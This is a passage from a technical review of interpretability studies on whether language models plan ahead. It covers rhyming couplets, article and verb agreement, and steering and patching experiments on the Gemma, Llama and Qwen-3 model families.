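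Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui ran the original prompt with only the last word's hidden state replaced and saved the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. The model then produced the other rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the highest rate achieved by replacing the whole hidden state. Random sets of heads had no effect. Adding more heads lowered the rate, to 32% with fifteen, but the small sample makes this drop hard to interpret.

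Ma and Rui found that Gemma-3-27B was the only model they tested that uses the line break. This is consistent with Maar and colleagues' result for Gemma2 9B, because Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference between models, since across the two studies a model with 9 billion parameters has the mechanism and one with 70 billion doesn't.

Gemma3 27B also doesn't rely only on the line break to rhyme. The model still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the last word or the line break, but not when they blocked both.

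### A plan or a look back at the cue

Suppose a first line ends in "pain". One model selects "rain" as the rhyme at that point and writes a line that leads to it. Another writes about the same subject but selects a rhyme only near the end, using the hidden state at "pain". If a researcher makes that hidden state more like the one for "sick", both models will end their lines with a word like "trick", even though the second had no plan to change and only read a different cue.

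Last-word steering usually works best in the lower layers, where the hidden state still mainly describes the word itself, so steering or patching the last word may often have changed the cue. This is the main problem with both methods, and it affects most of the positive results across open models.

The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own. But a model could copy the sound of "pain" there without choosing a word, and the five heads in Gemma-3-27B may be doing only that. The handoff shows where the model gets the rhyme from in later layers, but not whether it has already chosen "rain".

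More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Maar and colleagues steered two models at the line break towards either "light" or "night" after a first line ending in "tight". Both words fit the rhyme, so copying the sound can't explain a preference for one of them. Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. This is some evidence that the models plan a specific word, especially the larger model. However, the steering vectors came from a handful of first lines that strongly suggested "light" or "night", so they could also have encoded the subject of those lines.

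The regeneration test answers part of the objection. If a model ignored the rhyme until the last word, there would be no reason for its second line to favour the rhyme once the first line was removed. But a model could also pass the test by attending to "pain" throughout the second line and making words that often come before "rain" or "vain" more likely, without ever choosing between the two. The two heads in Gemma2 9B seem to work in a similar way, since they attend to the end of the first line from every later token.

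Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. Maar and colleagues' results meet their own definition, because a rhyme sound is a property of the later word. They are weaker evidence for the stricter claim that a model picks a particular word first, as Claude seemed to do with "rabbit".

Hanna and Ameisen found a weaker effect on the middle of the line with a different version of the test. They kept the first line and gave each model, now unsteered, the words it had written under steering, except the last. The models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, which Hanna and Ameisen interpret as a lack of strong backward planning. The two findings are compatible, because the words in between may favour the new rhyme when the first line is missing, but not strongly enough to outweigh a visible first line that favours the original one.

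### How universal the result is

At ICLR, Maar and colleagues claimed that "implicit planning is a universal mechanism", present from 1 billion parameters upwards. Their data support the weaker claim that, in every model they tested, the coming rhyme had some influence on earlier words and the coming noun was associated with a change in the article before it. This corrects the idea that only very large models show anything like planning.

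The behaviour looks widespread, but "universal" is too strong for 23 models from three companies, all tested on English couplets and short questions. Beating chance is also a low bar, and the team found weaker effects in smaller models. "Mechanism" is even less convincing, because models seem to produce the behaviour in several ways. Only some use the line break, and even within Gemma2 9B, rhymes and answers depend on different attention heads.

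Nainani and colleagues' criticism of single prompts doesn't apply to this study. The domain is still fairly narrow, and each new task needs its own steering vectors, much as it would need its own probes. The researchers fixed the steering position but not its distance from the rhyme.

### A replication claim and its correction

In April 2026, Jacopin reported replicating the planning site from the Claude study in two small base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. He repeated Anthropic's location sweep using openly available cross-layer transcoders, suppressing features for the expected rhyme and injecting a feature for a different word.

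His prompts were four-line poems with the last word missing. In one, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth reads "And found a hidden passage". Injecting "around" had almost no effect at any token except the last, where it raised the word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.457. In Llama, the best result for the main example was 0.777.

The model produces its next word at the final token, so this result shows only that the feature can make the model say "around" immediately. Jacopin corrected his claim in a revised version in July 2026. In a note at the start, he explains that what he had called the planning site is the final prompt token, and that later experiments found that the line break has no causal effect in these models. He now claims to have replicated only the finding that the intervention works at a single position, which is compatible with improvisation.

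The paper also identifies attention heads that, according to Jacopin, carry the planning decision to the output. In this measurement, he lists the planning site as position 23, which in his example poem is the word "about" at the end of the third line. Without steering, two of these heads give that word 32% and 49% of their attention from the final token. Attention alone doesn't show what a head contributes, but an improvising model would be expected to attend to "about" just before the rhyme.

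Jacopin had also tried six methods, including mean-difference vectors and activation patching, that did not steer on transcoder features in this way. None made Gemma 2 2B choose the target word. He first concluded that transcoders were necessary to observe planning, but in the revised paper he limits this conclusion to the methods he tested. His criterion was also stricter than Maar and colleagues' because one particular word had to become the model's top prediction, whereas they accepted any word with the right rhyme.

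### Letting the model write the whole line

When a prompt ends just before the rhyme, the model has no line left to plan. In September 2026, Jacopin therefore ended the prompts at the line break after the third line and had the models write the whole fourth line.

When Jacopin injected "around" at the line break, Gemma began 703 of 720 lines with that word. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in the poem's expected rhyme. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 of 720, but this increase disappeared once he excluded lines ending in the injected word itself. This test of planning is inconclusive because he had selected features that make the model write a word, and these could easily differ from features that represent a plan to write the word later.

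Jacopin's patching experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use features. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which called for a different rhyme in each poem. He then replaced Gemma's hidden state at the line break, in every layer, with the one from the other poem. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

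The model rhymed correctly in only about 28% of lines without the patch, which limits the size of the effect the experiment could have shown. Still, if the line break fully determined the rhyme, the patch should have redirected a few hundred lines. The experiment could detect a redirection rate as low as 1.4%, so any plan it missed would have to be rare or have little influence.

The controls that Jacopin describes don't include replacing the hidden state at the last word of the third line, which would have shown how often patching can redirect a rhyme in these poems at all. In Ma and Rui's experiments, patching that position had a strong effect in every Gemma-3 model from 4 billion parameters upwards, while patching the line break had no effect below 27 billion. Jacopin's negative result for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma fits this pattern.

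### The verdicts on Gemma-2-2B

After the correction, the main experiments on Gemma-2-2B agree more than their original descriptions suggest:

| Study | Version | Prompt | Intervention | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Tuned | One first line | Removing features before the rhyme | The next word, the words in between and the rhyme all change | No feature qualified |
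| Jacopin, April | Base | Four-line poem without its last word | Injecting a feature at each token | The injected word becomes likely as the next word | Only the final token worked |
| Jacopin, September | Base | Three lines | Injecting a feature at the line break | The new line ends in the injected rhyme | No reliable change |
| Jacopin, September | Base | Three lines, the third with a new rhyme | Replacing the hidden state at the line break | The new line takes the other poem's rhyme | 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 |

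None of these experiments found a planned rhyme at the line break. The experiment in the first row gives the weakest evidence because it covers only one couplet. The one in the last row gives the strongest, but it tests only one position in the base model.

Maar and colleagues probably have no results for Gemma 2 2B, since the plan on their Manifund page lists only the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2. Jacopin tried to fill this gap by running what he calls their exact protocol on the 2B model, and found that steering increased its rate of rhyming by 20 percentage points.

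His version differs in important ways. He steered at a fixed layer, about 80% of the way through the network. Maar and colleagues searched all the layers and found that last-word steering typically worked in lower ones. He also reports how often the models rhymed, whereas the original study counted lines with the new rhyme. His sample seems small, too. In Llama 3.2 3B, six changed lines lowered the rhyme rate from 60% to 30%, which implies a sample of about 20 lines.

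Jacopin also objects that the same multiplier produces steering vectors of very different lengths in different models. This is less of a problem than he suggests, because each vector is a multiple of the average difference between that model's hidden states for two rhymes, so its length adjusts to their scale.

The prompt may be a bigger source of disagreement. Jacopin found that the base version of Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given a single first line, but rhymed 78% of the time after a priming couplet with a different rhyme. A researcher who tested this version with single lines would find no planned rhymes because the model wasn't rhyming. The rhyme rate also depends on other details, as it was only 20% to 42% in the patching experiment, where the model also saw a complete couplet first.

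This can't explain the negative results in the table, because Nainani and colleagues used the tuned version, which did rhyme "habit" with "grab it", and Jacopin primed the base version. But Maar and colleagues found that models that rhyme well also score higher on their planning measures, so the base version may be less likely to plan than the tuned one. None of these studies patched the tuned version at both the last word and the line break on a large set of poems.

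## Planning and model size in the Qwen-3 family

Gemma, Llama and Qwen models differ in training data, vocabulary and architecture as well as size, so comparisons between them can't isolate the effect of size. Hanna and Ameisen compared models within one family, using transcoders to trace circuits in the instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They had no transcoders for the 32-billion-parameter model, so they tested only its output. Because they had one model of each size, a quirk of a single training run could still look like an effect of size.

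### Agreement with a word that comes later

The short-distance tasks use grammatical agreement. The planned word comes two tokens after the end of the prompt, and the token in between has to agree with it:

| Task | Example prompt | Next token | Planned token | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 353 for "a", 105 for "an" |
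| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es (the sea animal with eight tentacles is) | el | pulpo (octopus) | 223 for "el", 188 for "la" |

A model that always wrote "a" would get 77% of the a/an prompts right without planning, so the researchers report recall separately for "a" and "an". Recall for "an" is the share of prompts calling for "an" on which the model writes "an".

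All the models had recall above 0.8 for "a". The two smallest never wrote "an", and recall for it rose smoothly through the middle sizes. Of the five models with traced circuits, only the 14B model exceeded 0.8 for "an". The is/are task was easier. The 4B model scored just below chance on prompts that needed "is", but the 8B and larger models got them all right. In Spanish, recall for "la" improved with size but never passed 0.6, perhaps because Qwen-3 is weaker in languages other than English and Chinese.

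Hanna and Ameisen tested whether small models fail the is/are task because they can't work out the answer. They supplied the verb, either right or wrong, and let the models continue. Every model gave the right number after the right verb, and the small ones nearly always gave it after the wrong verb too, producing text like "there are 1 dog". The small models could do the subtraction by the time they reached the number, but they hadn't used the result to choose the verb one token earlier, which is a clear case of improvisation.

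Errors on a/an are harder to interpret than errors on is/are. A model that writes "a" after "Someone who handles financial records is" may have planned "bookkeeper", which takes "a". Recall for "an" therefore probably understates how often models plan. The is/are task avoids this problem because each question has only one correct grammatical number.

### The "accountant" circuit

To find out how the 14B model arrives at "an", the researchers traced its prediction backwards, much as Anthropic's team did with "rabbit" in Claude. The transcoders have 163,840 features per layer. Before the sentence about financial records, the prompt includes a completed example about a biologist, because without one the models often wrote something other than an article. The circuit has three stages:

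1. At "is", the last token of the prompt, features for accountants are active, although the word hasn't appeared.
2. They activate features that raise the score of "accountant" or its opening letters. The researchers label one of these *say "acc"*.
3. These in turn activate *say "an"* features, which raise the score of "an".

The accountant features aren't specific to planning, as they also respond to ordinary text about accountants. The same was true of Claude's "rabbit" features.

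The smaller models had similar features, including models that did poorly on the task. Far fewer appeared in Spanish, and the ones found there responded to the English word. This might help explain the poor results, because "octopus" has no grammatical gender and so doesn't indicate whether to write "el" or "la".

### Removing the planned word and boosting it

The team then tested whether these features affect the choice of article. For each prompt, a program selected features that were active at the last token and met one of two criteria: the feature raised the planned word's score, or the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. The researchers set these features to zero where the model had chosen the right article and multiplied their activity by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

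Removing the features made "an" less likely on prompts where it was correct, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on prompts where "a" was correct, plausibly because "a" is the default and a model needs information about the noun only to choose "an" instead. Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that they have much of the same circuit but don't use it reliably.

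A count of active features supports this. On prompts that called for "an", the 4B and 8B models had many planning features active when they answered correctly and notably fewer when they didn't. The two smallest models rarely had any. The 14B model had many whether or not it answered correctly, so its remaining errors need another explanation. The paper suggests weak links to the *say "an"* features but doesn't test this.

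As a control, the researchers changed the same number of randomly chosen features that were active at the same token. Removing random features occasionally did some harm, but boosting them never helped. Nainani and colleagues' study of code lacked this kind of control. The results here make general disruption an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that the effect depends on the particular noun. A stronger test would be to insert the features for "bookkeeper" and see whether the model switches to "a".

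Hanna and Ameisen tested planning in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "head" in "four head of cattle". The right measure word depends on the noun. The researchers suppressed the features for one sentence's planned noun and boosted the features for the noun planned in another sentence. The measure word changed to match the inserted noun in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. These percentages are rough because they come from all possible pairings of only ten sentences. Still, the result extends the evidence to another language and shows that the content of the inserted features matters.

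These experiments mostly test backward planning. In the a/an task, the paper reports how the interventions changed the article's probability, but not whether the model then wrote a different noun. The evidence that the features also produce the noun comes from a separate test, in which boosting them in the middle of children's stories often made the planned word appear.

### Whether "an accountant" is one stored phrase

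The accountant features could favour "an" without the model reasoning back from the noun. A feature's direction affects the score of every token, and the direction for "accountant" might happen to raise the score of "an" too. Combined with a general tendency to write an article at that point, this would be enough to produce "an".

To test this, the researchers changed the planning features while holding the other features at their original values, which blocks any effect that passes through the *say "an"* features. Removing the planning features then did less harm, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped, so most of the original effect passes through later features. In the children's stories, boosting often produced the planned word but rarely put "a" or "an" before it. That fits the same conclusion, although it also means the circuit prepares an article only where the sentence already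 needs one.

Hanna and Ameisen cite "there is 1 dog left" to answer the objection that "an accountant" is one stored phrase, but the example is weaker evidence than it seems. All the prompts that need "is" have the same answer, 1, and the interventions on the is/are task affected only those prompts. The causal evidence therefore concerns a single planned token, and a learned link between "one left" and "there is" could account for it. The larger models also changed the number to fit the verb: when the researchers supplied "is" where "are" was correct, the 14B and 32B models tended to write "1" instead of the true difference. A firm plan for the number should have persisted despite the wrong verb, as it apparently did in Gemma3 27B when Maar and colleagues made the same change.

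The a/an prompts that supplied the wrong article give better evidence against the stored-phrase explanation. The best models still wrote the intended noun 30% to 40% of the time. A model that stored "an accountant" only as a unit would be unlikely to write "a accountant". The Chinese results also count against this explanation, at least where the same measure word goes with many nouns.

Even if the objection were right, the model would have determined the content of the phrase before generating its first token. But there would be no separate step from the noun to the article, which backward planning requires.

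### How the models find a rhyme

To test planning across a whole line, the researchers used 985 opening lines that Qwen-3 32B had written on 43 topics. The 14B model completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme, or 80% when matching vowels also counted. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit." The 0.6B model followed the same opening with "And where the stars are born, they sing", which doesn't rhyme.

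The team traced the circuits behind the rhyming word in up to 100 successful couplets per model. Most circuits in the larger models show the same process. There is little sign of a plan when the model starts the second line. Near the end of that line, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry become active and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads pick up features for the sound of that ending, which then raise the scores of rhyming words.

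The graphs don't explain why the heads look back, so the researchers checked this part with interventions:

- Suppressing the end-of-line features at the end of the first line cut the rhyme rate from 100% (they had selected successful couplets) to below 20% in every model but the smallest.
- Suppressing the near-the-end features in the second line had a similar effect.
- Boosting the near-the-end features early in the second line made the rhyme appear more than two tokens sooner. Some models then kept on rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

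This process resembles improvisation more than planning. The model retrieves the sound just before using it and doesn't seem to carry a chosen word through the line.

### Changing the rhyme at the end of the first line

Hanna and Ameisen nevertheless classify part of the process as forward planning, based on a steering experiment. They first had to find the rhyme features automatically, which was difficult because Qwen-3 splits a rhyme such as "-ayed" into separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. Their rule selects features that respond to short word fragments that share an opening vowel or closing consonant. It selects few false matches but misses a fair number of real ones.

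At the end of the first line, they multiplied the existing rhyme features by −3 and added the rhyme features from another couplet at 7 times their usual activity. The 14B model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, given that the model normally rhymes only 60% of the time and the rule misses some features. If matching vowels also count as rhymes, the rate was as high as 60%.

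*Where's the Plan?*, by other researchers, found the same growth with size in this family using a different method, last-word patching. The share of completions that switched rhyme was 1% in Qwen3-0.6B, 15% in the 1.7B model, 42% in the 4B, 53% in the 8B and 76% in the 32B. Part of this growth must come from rhyming ability, since a model that seldom rhymes can't often switch to another rhyme. The size needed for a given success rate also differs between families. The same intervention succeeded 87% of the time in a 3B Llama-3 model, more often than in the largest Qwen3 model.

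It is doubtful that this is forward planning. Like other steering at the last word, it may only change the cue that the model attends back to later. The circuit makes this reading more likely because it shows the model attending back to that cue near the end of the line.

### Does the middle of the line prepare for the rhyme?

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the original earlier than randomly sampled lines did.

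The researchers tested whether the new words in the steered second lines made the new rhyme more likely, as they should if they prepared for it. They took the original and steered versions of each second line, removed the last word from both, and had the model complete each version after the original first line, while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The new rhyme appeared about equally often after both versions.

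Without steering, the original rhyme appeared nearly 60% of the time after the steered words, compared with nearly 100% after the original words. At face value, the gap suggests the original words prepare for the original rhyme much better.

But Hanna and Ameisen point out that they selected couplets that the model had rhymed successfully, which inflates the higher figure. When a model rereads its own line and picks the highest-scoring word, it will nearly always pick the same word as before. They could have made a fairer baseline by sampling another unsteered line for the same couplet and cutting off its last word. The 60% is also close to the 14B model's general rhyming rate, so the steered words don't seem to interfere much with the old rhyme.

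The result is mostly negative, with a slight trend towards backward planning in the 8B and 14B models. Maar and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their steering experiments, in which they removed the first line. Keeping that line makes the test stricter and closer to how the model normally writes a couplet.

### Features that set up a short phrase

A minority of the 14B model's couplet circuits contain something closer to a planned word, a feature that promotes one specific word and is active before the model reaches that word. In one couplet that ends "in the night", a *say "night"* feature helps produce the whole phrase. Such features often appear when the rhyming word needs a few words to lead into it.

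To test whether features such as *say "night"* can shape the words that come before their target word, the researchers boosted them to 3, 5 or 7 times their original activity while the models continued fragments of simple children's stories. They tried up to ten target words per model. One story normally read "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With *say "night"* boosted, it became "She saw a cat in the night". Boosting *say "dream"* often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream".

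A good result had to contain the target word, read coherently up to that word and include new words that prepare for it. A program checked whether the target word was present. A Claude model rated coherence. Its ratings matched the researchers' on 80% of a sample, and most of its errors were accepting incoherent text. The researchers checked for the preparatory words themselves in 100 outputs per model, chosen from those that had passed the other two checks.

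Larger models produced the target more often and prepared for it more often. But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs met all three conditions. Stronger steering sometimes made a model write the target where it didn't fit, or write only the target.

These examples show the model choosing a few words to reach a later one, which the couplet test did not show. The stored-phrase objection still applies, since "in the night" and "American dream" are common expressions. Hanna and Ameisen themselves suggest that the models may work by boosting familiar word sequences that end in the planned word. Even then, the steering shows only what the features can do at several times their normal strength, not how often they guide an ordinary sentence.

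### Planning learned one task at a time

Hanna and Ameisen doubt that Qwen-3 has a general ability to plan, because the results for agreement and rhyme were so different. They think a model learns to plan separately for each kind of task, when the task is common enough, matters enough for predicting text and is simple enough for a model of its size. A larger model has room for more of these skills, so planning appears to grow with scale. The circuits often share a pattern in which features for the planned word activate features for the words that should precede it, but their components differ from task to task.

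Their comparison with Qwen-3's base models provides some support. The base models were slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing "an", but much worse at choosing "is", even though they could work out the number. If both tasks drew on a single planning ability, tuning should have shifted them in the same direction. The researchers suggest that the results differ because the a/an task resembles pre-training text, while the is/are task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises.

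Maar and colleagues also found that different attention heads matter for rhymes and for answers in Gemma2 9B. They describe the circuits as similar in shape but different in detail, and take this as a sign of a general mechanism. So the two teams largely agree on the facts but disagree about how strongly a shared pattern supports a general mechanism.

Different circuits are only moderate evidence that models learn to plan separately for each task. Choosing an article and building a line of verse require different outputs, so the later stages of the circuits would differ even if the model selected a target the same way in both tasks. The frequency explanation is also untested, since the paper doesn't measure how common each task is in the training data or how much it affects the loss. Researchers could test it by checking whether planning for "an", "is" and rhymes appears during one model's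 training in the order that frequency predicts.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds pressure to plan

Hanna and Ameisen also hypothesize that planning is so limited because backward planning is hard to learn. A model has to represent the later word and also learn what that word requires of the words before it. Ordinary training rewards this only weakly, since teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens. If the model favours "a" where the text has "an", it is penalized for that one token, but it still predicts "accountant" after the correct article.

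In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own text and receives a reward for the result. If it writes "a" when the noun it would otherwise use needs "an", it must either make a grammatical error or use a different noun. On this account, on-policy training should put more pressure on the model to choose early words that fit the later ones.

The argument is plausible, but the pressure exists only where the reward depends on the choice. A reward for correct answers to maths problems would not discourage "a accountant". It might encourage a model to plan the steps of a solution, but none of the agreement or rhyme tests would detect that planning.

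The evidence so far is indirect. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally score higher than base models on their planning measures, and suggest that typical post-training may boost planning. According to Pochinkov and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback changes how models represent future information. But instruction tuning usually combines several kinds of training, so a difference between base and tuned models can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

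The Qwen-3 results are mixed. Hanna and Ameisen use the choice between "a" and "an" to explain their hypothesis, but the tuned models did slightly worse than the base models on that task. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the tuning may never have rewarded correct articles. A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same task, one by imitating correct examples and the other by reinforcement learning on its own output. If the hypothesis is right, removing the planned-word features should do more damage in the copy trained by reinforcement learning.
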